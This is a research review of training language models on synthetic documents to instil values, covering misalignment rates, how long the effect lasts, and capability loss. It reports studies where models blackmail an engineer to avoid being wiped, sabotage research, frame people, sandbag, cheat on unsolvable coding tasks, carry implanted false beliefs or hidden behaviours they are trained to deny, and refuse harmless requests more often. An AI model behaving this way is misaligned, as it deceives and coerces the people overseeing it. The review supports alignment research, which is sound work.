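When 2% of the examples (about 200 chats) opposed the spec, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% in the one trained without them. The increases are about equal in percentage points, so in that sense the documents did not make the model less sensitive to bad examples. But the original assistant's rate was 67%, so the model trained on the documents kept more than half of its improvement, while the other lost nearly all of it. At 20% opposing examples, the model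 trained on the documents was back at 67%. Qwen3 changed more slowly and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples opposed the spec.

Li and colleagues had run a similar experiment and found much less effect from opposing examples. But before any opposing examples were added, their Qwen2.5 models already showed about 50% misalignment with documents and 70% without, compared with 5% and 48% in their main results. A model that starts near the original assistant's rate has little room to get worse, so the smaller effect is weak evidence of robustness. The reproduction by Baines and colleagues is better evidence because its starting rates agree with both the main results and the released models. Its exact numbers may still differ from what the original training would give, because they had to rebuild the training code and the opposing examples.

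### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues used a similar approach to investigate why Claude 4 models did badly on the agentic misalignment test. In one scenario, the model learns that an employee called Kyle is going to wipe it, and sees emails about his affair that it could use to blackmail him. They report that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs. They attribute the models' poor results to post-training in which nearly all the safety data consisted of chats without tools, so the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining.

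In support of this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a research-sabotage scenario a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have been partly specific to the character called Claude, with less effect on how the model played other AIs.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the test, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. For the document experiments, the researchers trained a base model on the documents and then on a general set of chats. The baseline was trained only on the same chats. As in the Qwen experiments, it was not a matched control.

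The documents included discussions of Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that act in line with it. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The best large mixture, which included many positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another series, training on more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million.

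Adding stories to the other documents was surprisingly useful, reducing blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows what they call good mental health. The AI sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration describes its thoughts. The researchers do not know whether the psychological theme was necessary or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work.

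Tice and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from training on classic fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters. Anthropic's stories focused more on the AI's decisions and reasons, and Anthropic's models were more capable, so either difference could explain the better result.

There is some evidence that the models absorbed the constitution and did not just memorise it. Models that recalled more facts about it also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less. But the models differed in how many tokens of documents they had seen, and more training could have improved all three scores independently. The models' answers about what Claude believes also differed from their answers about what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what Claude is like without fully applying the description to itself.

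### What chat training achieved without the documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4 with chat-format data alone. They measured its average misalignment rate in scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of the model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of such data lowered it to about 1%.

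They then wrote chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, like the security architect's question about the power grid. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats matched the result from 85 million tokens of the more similar scenarios. The model trained on the advice chats also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the replies. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%.

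These results are relevant to capability loss because training on 3 million tokens should disturb a model much less than training on 300 million, other things being equal. They do not show that the documents are unnecessary. The researchers applied the two methods to different models and scored them on different sets of scenarios, so 1% and 19% are not directly comparable. Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents and good chat data worked best together. Still, a developer worried about losing abilities has reason to try a small, carefully written set of chats first, and then check how much a document phase adds.

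### After reinforcement learning

The researchers next tested whether the improvement survived reinforcement learning, using four versions of a Haiku-class model (one of Anthropic's smaller models). One version had only general finetuning. The other three were trained on the documents first, followed by the same general finetuning in one version, carefully written chats about harmlessness in another, and carefully written chats about the model's values in the third. All four then had reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm.

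Kutasov and colleagues report that the versions that started out better stayed ahead throughout the run, both in avoiding bad behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour. The comparison between the two versions with general finetuning is the most informative for a late-stage phase, because those two differ only in the documents.

However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The baseline did not catch up under this training, but that is weaker evidence that the effect would survive a long run of training on mathematics and coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods are no substitute for good rewards, and would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

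The scores of Anthropic's released models do not settle the question either. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely on this test, but Anthropic changed many parts of their training at once. It also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

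### The missing capability results

Kutasov and colleagues give no scores for mathematics, coding, tool use or general knowledge in their account of these experiments. Li and colleagues give none in their summary of model spec midtraining, and Baines and colleagues did not test such abilities when they reproduced it. The published behaviour results therefore do not show that training on such documents leaves other abilities intact.

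The gap also makes the behaviour results harder to interpret. To blackmail someone in the agentic misalignment test, a model has to follow a long email history, notice the compromising information and use a tool correctly, so a model that had become worse at any of these would look better behaved. The experiment with opposing examples provides some evidence against this explanation. With 20% opposing chats, the Qwen2.5 model returned to the original assistant's misalignment rate. Single-exchange chats are unlikely to have rebuilt a lost ability to handle long email histories and tools, so the model had probably kept the skills that the harmful actions require. This result provides little evidence about harder tool use or subjects such as mathematics.

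Baines and colleagues ran two general benchmarks on models from a separate experiment about an invented shipping business. After training on documents about how an AI should assign the business's work, the models had largely unchanged MMLU scores and slightly lower scores for following instructions. Those documents taught a narrow set of business rules, so the results may not apply to documents about general values.

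Anthropic has used these methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, which makes a very large loss of ability unlikely. But outsiders could not detect a loss of a few points, because there are no public versions of those models that skipped the document phase. The Qwen models are easier to test. Li and colleagues released versions finetuned with and without the documents, so other researchers could compare their mathematics, coding and tool use without training anything new. The documents totalled 41 million tokens, which is small by the standards of modern training, and the researchers used them to train only an adapter, a small set of added parameters that leaves the original ones unchanged. Finding little or no loss in these models would therefore not rule out a larger loss from training every parameter on hundreds of millions of tokens.

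## Whether the added behaviour survives later training

Most late-stage phases come before post-training, which can restore lost abilities while removing the added behaviour. Suppose a phase lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers from 40% to 5% and its mathematics score by four points. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding then restores the four points, but the rate of deceptive answers rises back to 35%. A report that paired the 5% rate with the restored mathematics score would be misleading, because no checkpoint had both. Developers therefore need to measure behaviour and ability at the same checkpoint, preferably the finished assistant.

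Later training also changes models that never had the phase, so persistence is best measured against a comparison model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{(B_{\text{phase}} - B_{\text{comparison}})\ \text{after later training}}{(B_{\text{phase}} - B_{\text{comparison}})\ \text{before later training}}$$

Here $B$ is the score on a behaviour test. By this measure, about 45% of the separate phase's effect on the article questions survived post-training in Tice and colleagues' study. But that post-training was small by commercial standards and did not include reinforcement learning.

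### Reasoning training after the phase

OpenAI tested a pipeline closer to a commercial one, using a model about the size of o4-mini and no replay. It trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems, and a second on as many documents about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this phase. All three then had the same finetuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect.

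After this later training, the copy trained on the good documents still chose the aligned action most often on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and the copy trained on the bad documents did so least often. The gaps between the three copies were smaller than in the original study, and all three scored much higher than the original models. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

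The researchers also ran seven chat tests that have less in common with the documents. One measures deception in conversations selected from ChatGPT traffic, another measures compliance with the company's published rules for its models, and a third is a blackmail scenario. On five of the seven, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same. Of the other two, the copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, and the copy trained on bad documents did better on a set of dilemmas about human well-being. On every test, both copies scored at least as well as the copy that skipped the phase.

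OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in the story behaves. The improvement might also come from extra training of any kind, since there was no matched control with neutral documents.

The last group of tests involved actions. Some, from Apollo Research, check whether a model secretly breaks rules or deliberately underperforms. Others use coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, so a model that passes must have cheated. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The copy with the good documents did best on two individual tests and worst on another.

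The chat and action results could mean that reinforcement learning removed an effect the documents once had, or that the documents never affected behaviour so unlike their own contents. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the gap on the multiple-choice questions survived the same reinforcement learning. If the effect was erased, developers could move the phase later or repeat it, but they would need different documents if it never generalised.

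### What the capability tests could have missed

OpenAI reports that the three copies did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and that they scored as expected for models of their size and training. It does not give the scores or their confidence intervals.

GPQA Diamond has so few questions that a comparison can miss a sizeable loss. If the models answered 75% of the questions correctly, with one attempt per question, an unpaired comparison would detect a true five-point loss only about one time in five, and a loss of about 12 points four times in five. If the two models got different results on 20% of the questions, a paired comparison would detect a five-point loss about one time in three and a nine-point loss about four times in five.

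How small a difference the CodeForces test can detect depends on the number of problems, which OpenAI does not state. If there were 100 problems and each model solved half of them, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between two models would be about ±14 percentage points without pairing their results by problem.

Both tests also cover only abilities that the post-training exercised, so neither measures damage to other abilities. This gap matters because a phase with no replay is more likely than most to cause such damage.

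The result therefore only modestly supports the claim that behaviour can be added without reducing ability. The phase had no clear effect on ability, but at the same checkpoint it also had little effect on behaviour, except on questions like those in its documents.

### A choice between a charter and profit

Baines and colleagues designed a task, Dispatch, in which later training could support the added behaviour, oppose it or do neither. An AI clerk in an invented sea-trading region assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter, and another describes clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

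The charter never mentions price. A crew qualifies for a run if it has enough skill, holds any specialty the run requires and has completed fewer than three runs that week. Among the crews that qualify, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year. Three more rules settle ties.

In most of the finetuning examples, the charter and the profit rule lead to the same choice. In one, a crew called Kest is the only one with the skill for the run and also the cheapest, at 405 coins compared with 510 for the next crew. The clerk's reply names Kest without giving a reason, so the example fits both rules.

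The largest model in the study was GLM-4.5-Air, with 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens of documents (47.5 million tokens, repeated four times) and an equal amount of replay. They trained a control on the same total number of tokens, all replay. Each model was then trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction data and 8,192 Dispatch examples. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter in test cases where the charter and the profit rule favoured different crews.

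| Documents | All examples fit both rules | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| None (matched control) | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

When every example fitted both rules, the documents largely determined which rule the model used. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples showed a clerk breaking the charter to choose the cheapest crew, the rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the advantage over the control fell from 53 points to 8. The advantage shrank partly because the control was already near zero, but the documents' influence also weakened. They multiplied the odds of following the charter by about 15 in the first case and about 3 in the second.

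Baines and colleagues say that 2% of examples reversed the preference in both directions, but their model trained on profit documents did not fully reverse. When 2% of examples favoured the charter, it still chose the cheapest crew more often (46% of the time) than the charter's crew (38%).

Using more documents gave little protection. With a billion tokens of charter documents, the model followed the charter 17% of the time after training that included the 2% of opposing examples. When the examples fitted both rules, Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, followed the charter 75% of the time with the documents and 43% without them. After training on the opposing examples, the documents no longer gave it any advantage, and it followed the charter 5% of the time with them and 10% without.

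The researchers could not have detected this change by questioning the models. They compared two charter-trained GLM models, one given only examples fitting both rules and one also given the opposing 2%. Both showed about equal knowledge of the charter, recited it when asked how they would choose a crew, and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, so they differed only in their assignments. The opposing examples also made the model more sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

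The documents' effect may be less fragile than the 2% figure makes it look. The other 8,028 examples fit either rule, so the 164 opposing ones contain all the evidence in the finetuning data about which rule to use, and they all favour the same one. They also have the same format as the test. But a further experiment used 10% of examples favouring the charter, 10% favouring profit and 80% fitting both, and this balanced mix still removed most of the documents' effect. For a developer with messy post-training data, that is more worrying than the 2% result.

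Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too, even though its rewards favoured neither rule. The researchers trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the public assistant. After supervised finetuning on examples that fitted both rules, the charter documents gave a 34-point advantage over the control according to the main text, though the full results table implies 20. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

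With written reasoning, the documents improved charter-following moderately before reinforcement learning, and the improvement shrank slightly during it. In some cases, the model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The knowledge had persisted, but it no longer determined the choice. (The control for this experiment had less training than the charter model, 50 million tokens compared with 190 million, so the comparison is not a perfect one.)

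### Rules that the finetuning examples leave out

Developers hope that documents will cover situations that finetuning doesn't. The charter documents explain seven rules for choosing a crew, but only five of them determine the answer in any finetuning example. Baines and colleagues finetuned models on examples that clearly favoured the charter, then tested the other two rules, the weekly limit and one of the tie-breakers. GLM-4.5-Air followed them 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without.

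An improvement of 34 points is substantial, but a model that breaks an undemonstrated rule about half the time is not reliable. Part of the improvement came from worked examples in the documents, because it shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the examples of those two rules with general descriptions. In Gemma 3 12B, documents with worked examples of every rule raised charter-following from 22% to 65% after ambiguous finetuning, while documents with descriptions alone raised it only to 37%. Much of the apparent generalisation from principles may therefore be learning from demonstrations in another format.

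The researchers found a similar pattern with Python 4, an invented version of Python in which every line ends with two semicolons, lists are numbered from one, and functions cannot return values. The documents covered eight coding rules that the researchers tested, but the finetuning examples used only four of them. Before finetuning, the models had often used the other four rules correctly. The next table gives the percentage of test questions on which they did so.

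| Model | Tokens of documents | Before task finetuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 48 | 25 | 9 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 60 | 59 | 24 | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 75 | 68 | 50 | 67% |

The matched controls almost never used these rules, so the models must have learned them from the documents. The models then lost the rules even though none of the examples was meant to oppose them, much as a model can lose Korean when trained on English prose. The loss may be partly a change in default style, since a model trained on one style of code may still be able to produce others.

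The number of documents mattered more here than in Dispatch. When GLM-4.5-Air was trained on only 40 million tokens of Python 4 documents, its rate fell from 41% to 11%, a persistence of about 26%. So the larger model's better result in the table comes at least partly from its larger set of documents.

The Python 4 coding scores were also a misleading sign of whether the models applied the four missing rules. After finetuning, the models solved more of the problems, including ones whose reference solutions used those rules, but they nearly always used workarounds. For example, they multiplied two matrices step by step when the language has an operator for it.

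Reinforcement learning was less destructive in this setting. The researchers started from the public Gemma 4 31B assistant with the document changes added, finetuned it on 512 examples, and then used reinforcement learning with a program that runs Python 4 code. Use of the four demonstrated rules rose to over 70%, while use of the other four rose but levelled off at around 20%.

### Ability in models that kept the behaviour

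Baines and colleagues tested the capability of the GLM-4.5-Air models trained on 190 million tokens of documents and on finetuning examples that fitted both rules. They compared these models with a GLM-4.5-Air model that had no midtraining. The behaviour had survived in the midtrained models, where 90% of choices followed the charter, so the results are more relevant to the claim than scores from a model that had lost the behaviour.

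| Property | Test | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Academic knowledge | MMLU | largely unchanged |
| Following instructions | IFEval | slightly lower with charter or profit documents |
| Refusing harmless requests | XSTest | somewhat more refusals |
| Refusing harmful requests | StrongREJECT and related measures | close to the comparison model |
| Predicting ordinary web text | Perplexity on FineWeb | small changes |
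| Coherence of preferences | Decisiveness and consistency | lower |

Perplexity is computed from next-token loss, so the small changes in it suggest that the phase did not do serious general damage. The low learning rate probably helped, as did replay, which made up half the tokens. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001, compared with 0.000225 in Tice and colleagues' separate phase.

The small drop in instruction following could be sampling error, but the researchers report it for both kinds of document and not for the control, which is weak evidence that the documents caused it. Both kinds describe clerks who apply a single rule to every case, and training on them could plausibly make a model less responsive to users' requests.

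In the coherence tests, a model chooses between pairs of outcomes. The tests measure whether its choices form a consistent ranking and stay the same when the options swap places. A decline in coherence could make an assistant less predictable, though it isn't a loss of knowledge or skill in the usual sense. The extra refusals have a more obvious effect on users, who would get fewer answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous.

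These checks are some evidence that a model can keep the behaviour without losing much general knowledge. They did not cover mathematics, ordinary programming, tool use or languages other than English. The researchers trained most models only once, and the behaviour was a narrow business rule.

### Sensitivity to the training set-up

A phase may also work in one configuration and fail in another that looks similar. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied documents meant to protect a model from harmful data in later training. The documents introduce a new token that marks a "quarantine" mode, and explain that AI systems may misbehave in this mode for research purposes but behave well outside it.

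The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series on 300 million tokens of these documents and 300 million tokens of replay. After general chat training, they finetuned it on about 18,000 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous financial, medical or sporting advice, with the quarantine token in the system prompt. When they tested the model without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but was not trained on the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 17% and 41%, respectively.

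The quarantine documents provided real protection against thousands of harmful examples, whereas the charter documents failed to protect against 164. However, the two sets of documents had different purposes. The quarantine documents told the model in advance how to treat the harmful data, and a token in the prompt identified that data. Developers who don't know which of their examples are harmful could not use the method in this form.

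More text reduced misalignment only up to a point. With 10 million tokens of documents, the phase had little effect. The best result in a series of nine models came at 300 million tokens, with 26% misalignment on risky advice and 19% on the broader tests. At 1.8 billion tokens, those rates were 38% and 26%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the many descriptions of bad behaviour eventually outweigh the condition attached to them, but they did not test this. The 300-million-token model in this series was the main model retrained on a new sample of documents, and its misalignment rate on risky advice was 5 points higher than the original's, so small differences between single runs may not be meaningful.

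The effect also varied irregularly with model size. The researchers had tuned the procedure on the 120-billion-parameter model, and it was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the broader tests but made no notable difference to risky advice. Developers therefore cannot choose the number of documents using a small model and assume that number will suit a large one.

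Even without the special token, a prompt saying in ordinary words that the assistant was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%, and the word "sandbox" raised it to 38%. None of these prompts had produced any risky advice before the harmful finetuning. Testing only the default prompt would have made the protection look more complete than it was.

Inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than the quarantine documents did, and did about as well on the broader tests. In this method, developers put an instruction to give harmful advice in the prompt during finetuning and remove it afterwards, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the instruction. The method needs no extra documents, so it avoids any capability loss from training on them.

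O'Brien and colleagues report that their method caused no "catastrophic trade-offs" in general capabilities. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model lost less than a point or two on each ability.

### How far the negative results apply

The researchers who reported the negative results do not conclude that late-stage phases are useless. OpenAI tested only fictional scenarios in which an AI makes a good or bad choice. Its researchers suggest trying documents about a model's intended principles, demonstrations of good behaviour, more tokens, or adding the data earlier in training. Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents are closer to the first suggestion. Their effect survived reinforcement learning, although that training rewarded similar behaviour.

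Baines and colleagues say that their methods come from public descriptions and that leading developers may have better ones. Their opposing examples were also a deliberately hard test, since a commercial developer would not knowingly train its assistant to break its own principles and could search its post-training data for conflicts. But finding every conflict would be difficult, because reinforcement learning can reward cheating that no one intended, and a few hundred bad examples are easy to miss among millions.

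An invented charter for sea traders may also be easier to train away than honesty or concern for people, which appear throughout pretraining data and which ordinary post-training usually supports. But post-training in all the open-model experiments was brief. O'Brien and colleagues used 200,000 conversations for general chat training, whereas Nvidia's pipeline for the same model uses 7 million reasoning examples. Longer training gives the behaviour more time to fade and lost abilities more time to recover, so results from a short pipeline could mislead a developer about both.

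## Adding the phase to a model that is already an assistant

Developers can stop post-training from eroding a behaviour by training on the documents last, in a short extra run on a model that is already an assistant. But they usually choose this order to avoid repeating post-training. If they train on the documents first, they have to redo post-training afterwards, and again each time they revise the documents. Outside researchers often can't do that at all, because companies that release an open assistant seldom release everything they used to turn the base model into one.

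Training an assistant on documents such as essays and news articles risks weakening skills it learned in post-training, because the documents don't exercise them. These skills include recognising the special markers that separate the user's turns from its own, stopping when its reply is complete, writing tool calls in an exact syntax and following instructions about length or layout. Han and colleagues found that tokens missing from the new data become less probable. Ordinary prose lacks the markers for turns and tool calls, so training on it could plausibly make them less probable too.

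If the phase comes last, no later stage repairs the damage. But the loss is easier to measure, because developers can compare the new model's scores with those of the original assistant, which is the same model without the phase.

### Gemini 3 Flash: flat scores after severe losses

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. The team first trained it on documents written as Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has the traits, then on chats in which the assistant shows them. The team adapted this approach from Li and colleagues' model spec midtraining. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the chat replies with the relevant trait in its prompt, and the team removed that prompt before training.

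The first version of the pipeline started from a checkpoint that had already had Flash's ordinary supervised finetuning. Later, the team generally started from pretrained or midtrained checkpoints and mixed the new chats into the ordinary chat data. The team's final results therefore probably come mostly from models that were trained on the documents before they were trained to chat.

The training chats were single requests for difficult advice, and the team chose four behaviour tests that looked different:

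- Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client whose delusions escalate. The test measures whether Gemini endorses them.
- Gemini has tools and strong performance targets, and is tempted to break a constraint to meet them.
- Gemini works as an email agent in a version of the agentic misalignment test.
- An auditing model tries for five turns to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and decides before each turn whether to escalate, ease off or change approach.

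Chat finetuning improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Training on the documents improved the results on most of the tests, and often added to the effect of the chat finetuning.

The team checked capabilities with side-by-side comparisons of chat replies and with SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software bugs. It compared each model with one that had no synthetic data and found the results "mostly flat". SWE-bench is a good choice because it requires long sequences of tool calls, which the documents leave out, but it is not very precise. If the team used the common 500-problem version and the models solved about 70% of the problems, the 95% interval on an unpaired difference would be about ±5.7 points. The side-by-side comparisons are weaker evidence about ability, since judges may just like the new traits.

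Before these results, the team spent many weeks of full-time work without getting any benefit from the documents, and it "frequently experienced severe capability regressions". The team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped solve this, because the model did not yet have chat skills to lose. This is plausible, but the team did not test it separately. Over the same period, it also planned each document in more detail, criticised drafts more harshly, filtered out recurring patterns and switched to a fuller description of the traits that explained how to trade them off, and any of these changes could have helped. Training both the pretrained checkpoint and the assistant model on the final documents, then giving both the same chat finetuning, would show how much the starting point matters.

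For a developer who wants to add documents to a finished assistant, the failures are more relevant than the flat scores. They show that the phase can seriously harm a current commercial model, even when it is run by people who know the model well. But the early documents were also worse, so the failures don't show that the phase necessarily does such harm.

The synthetic chats also contained no tool calls, and the team sometimes found that training on them made the model worse at using tools too. The loss of tool use therefore probably depends less on whether the text is a document or a chat than on whether any of the training involves tools. Finetuning on synthetic chats alone, after the ordinary chat training had finished, was much more likely to produce strange behaviour than mixing them into the ordinary chat training.

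The model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" also learned this habit from a pattern in the chats, so its behaviour is a poor reason to reject training on documents. The team thinks documents can teach the broad features of good behaviour with less unwanted formatting.

To catch such patterns, the team had a language model read batches of training examples and list recurring features, then counted each feature in a larger sample. Two kinds of opening each appeared in more than 20% of the chats: validating the user's feelings, and directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise in the first sentence. The team filtered out the examples with each feature and retrained. The first kind of opening fell from 26% to 20% of replies and the second from 52% to 41%, but the scores on the delusion test hardly changed. Models can therefore pick up habits from synthetic data that the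 developer's tests don't detect, and the tests could also miss a small loss of ability.

The early document-trained models also learned to list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A developer who tested only recall of the traits could have accepted a damaged model that did not yet reliably show them.

### Documents about compassion for animals

A smaller study, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), reports numbers for behaviour in an assistant trained on documents. The study trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant from Meta, on 2,500 to 3,000 synthetic policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts in which concern for animals leads to better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals, but many claimed that empathy for other species arises by itself in an AI system when its developers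 train it to help people, tell the truth and avoid harm.

The researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. They scored both copies on 26 questions of their own. In one, a marine biologist has discovered small creatures called Klyr near deep-sea vents and asks what to consider before taking dozens of them to a laboratory. A language model marked each answer pass or fail on points such as whether it takes the animals' interests into account and admits uncertainty. The researchers then trained both copies further on ordinary chats unrelated to animals.

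| Unrelated chat examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The gap is statistically significant after 2,500 examples but not after 5,000. With the question-and-answer model as the comparison, persistence is 17% after 2,500 examples and about 1% after 5,000.

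The first row is weak evidence about which format is better, because the two copies learned from very different amounts of text. The document model learned from every token in its training text, while the chat model learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The document model learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion, about 27 times the chat model's 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say that they are comparing two whole training procedures.

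In the last row, the gap closed because the other model gained 10 points between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, while the document model gained about 4. The test seems to partly measure the ability to answer questions well. For instance, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.2% to between 17% and 20% after training on general chats.

A better control in the same study gives a more favourable result. The researchers used the same procedure to write documents about urban density and trained another copy of the assistant on them. They then trained this copy and a compassion-trained copy on 5,000 unrelated examples each. The compassion model scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%, a significant difference. So after 5,000 examples, the compassion documents had lost their advantage over questions and answers about animals, but they still had an effect compared with neutral documents.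 The evidence is limited to one small model and 26 questions. The researchers repeated each question 30 times, but that does not make up for having so few.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their result is less durable than that of Tice and colleagues because they started from an assistant instead of a base model. One of their own experiments gives some reason to doubt this, because it started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary chat finetuning still greatly reduced the compassion scores. The amount of text is another possible explanation, since Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many document tokens.

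### One HellaSwag score

The study tested capability only on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage from four options. The original assistant scored 0.77 and the document-trained one 0.79 (±0.042 each; p = 0.733 for the difference). Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that the documents did not harm the model's capabilities.

They label the margins as 95% confidence intervals, but the p-value fits only if they are standard errors. In that case, the number of questions for each model was about

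$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2} = \frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{0.042^2} \approx 100$$

and the standard error of the difference was about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.042$, or 5.9 points. The 95% interval on the change then runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 14. A true loss would have to be around 17 points for a test of this size to detect it four times in five. HellaSwag's standard validation set has about 10,000 questions, and using all of them would have narrowed the interval to roughly ±1.2 points.

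HellaSwag is among the tests least likely to show damage from training on documents, however many questions are used, because picking the next sentence of a passage is close to what a model does in that training. The study did not directly measure the skills at risk in an assistant, which are following instructions, keeping to the chat format and using tools. The base model scored zero on every capability benchmark the researchers tried, so they switched to assistants for this check. Those zeros probably reflect the answer format, since a base model can usually continue a passage sensibly, and they show how strongly such scores depend on that format.

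### What belief-implanting studies checked

Outside the large companies, researchers who implant false beliefs in models have the most experience of training assistants on documents. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and implanted one invented fact at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F. For each fact, they trained only an adapter, as Li and colleagues did, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

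The web pages, and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document that the model was not trained to predict, were there to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Without them, the trained model tended to do so. An assistant that mentions oven temperatures when asked about tax law is less useful, even if it still knows as much tax law as before.

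Their tests measured how deeply the model believed the false fact, and some required practical work. In one, the model had to write code for a smart oven, and a judge checked which baking temperature the code assumed. The trained models used the false facts consistently in such tasks, so they must have kept at least some ability to write code and use tools. But the judge scored only whether an answer matched the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. If training had made some replies incoherent, many would have been left out of the results instead of counting against the model.

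Slocum and colleagues based their procedure on an earlier Anthropic study of belief modification, which did check for capability loss. That study taught models false information about hazardous subjects and reported that the models' capabilities were otherwise unaffected.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviews which properties were measured in 11 earlier studies that deliberately trained a behaviour or belief into a model, not all of them with documents. All 11 reported how often the model showed the behaviour. Four, including the Anthropic study, reported a test of general knowledge. Four partly reported the quality of ordinary chat, and none reported it fully. The review lists Slocum and colleagues' paper as reporting neither general knowledge nor chat quality.

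Their own experiments show why that omission matters, because in two cases the rate of the target behaviour did not reveal damage elsewhere. Two small models trained on the false baking temperature showed the target behaviour about equally often, but one had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Another set of released models, trained on short answers rather than documents, had learned a hidden rule for answering yes or no. Their chat scores were about 86% of the original assistant's, and one produced no explanation when asked for the reason behind an answer.

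### Damage in models altered for research

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault, in order to study the fault or test ways of finding it. Many model organisms are finished assistants with an extra training phase, so they provide useful evidence about what such phases do. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note by Arcadia Alignment from June 2026, tests several released collections and finds that many of the models keep their general knowledge but get worse in other ways.

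The most relevant collection of models comes from *AuditBench* (2026), which trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, and all were then trained not to confess to it. Arcadia Alignment also tested models trained to play strong characters and others trained on narrowly harmful data.

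Most of the altered models did well on MMLU, but compared with the assistants they came from, they followed instructions considerably less well, predicted ordinary web text less accurately and made less consistent choices between pairs of outcomes. None came close to its original across all the tests. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed nearly all of these losses.

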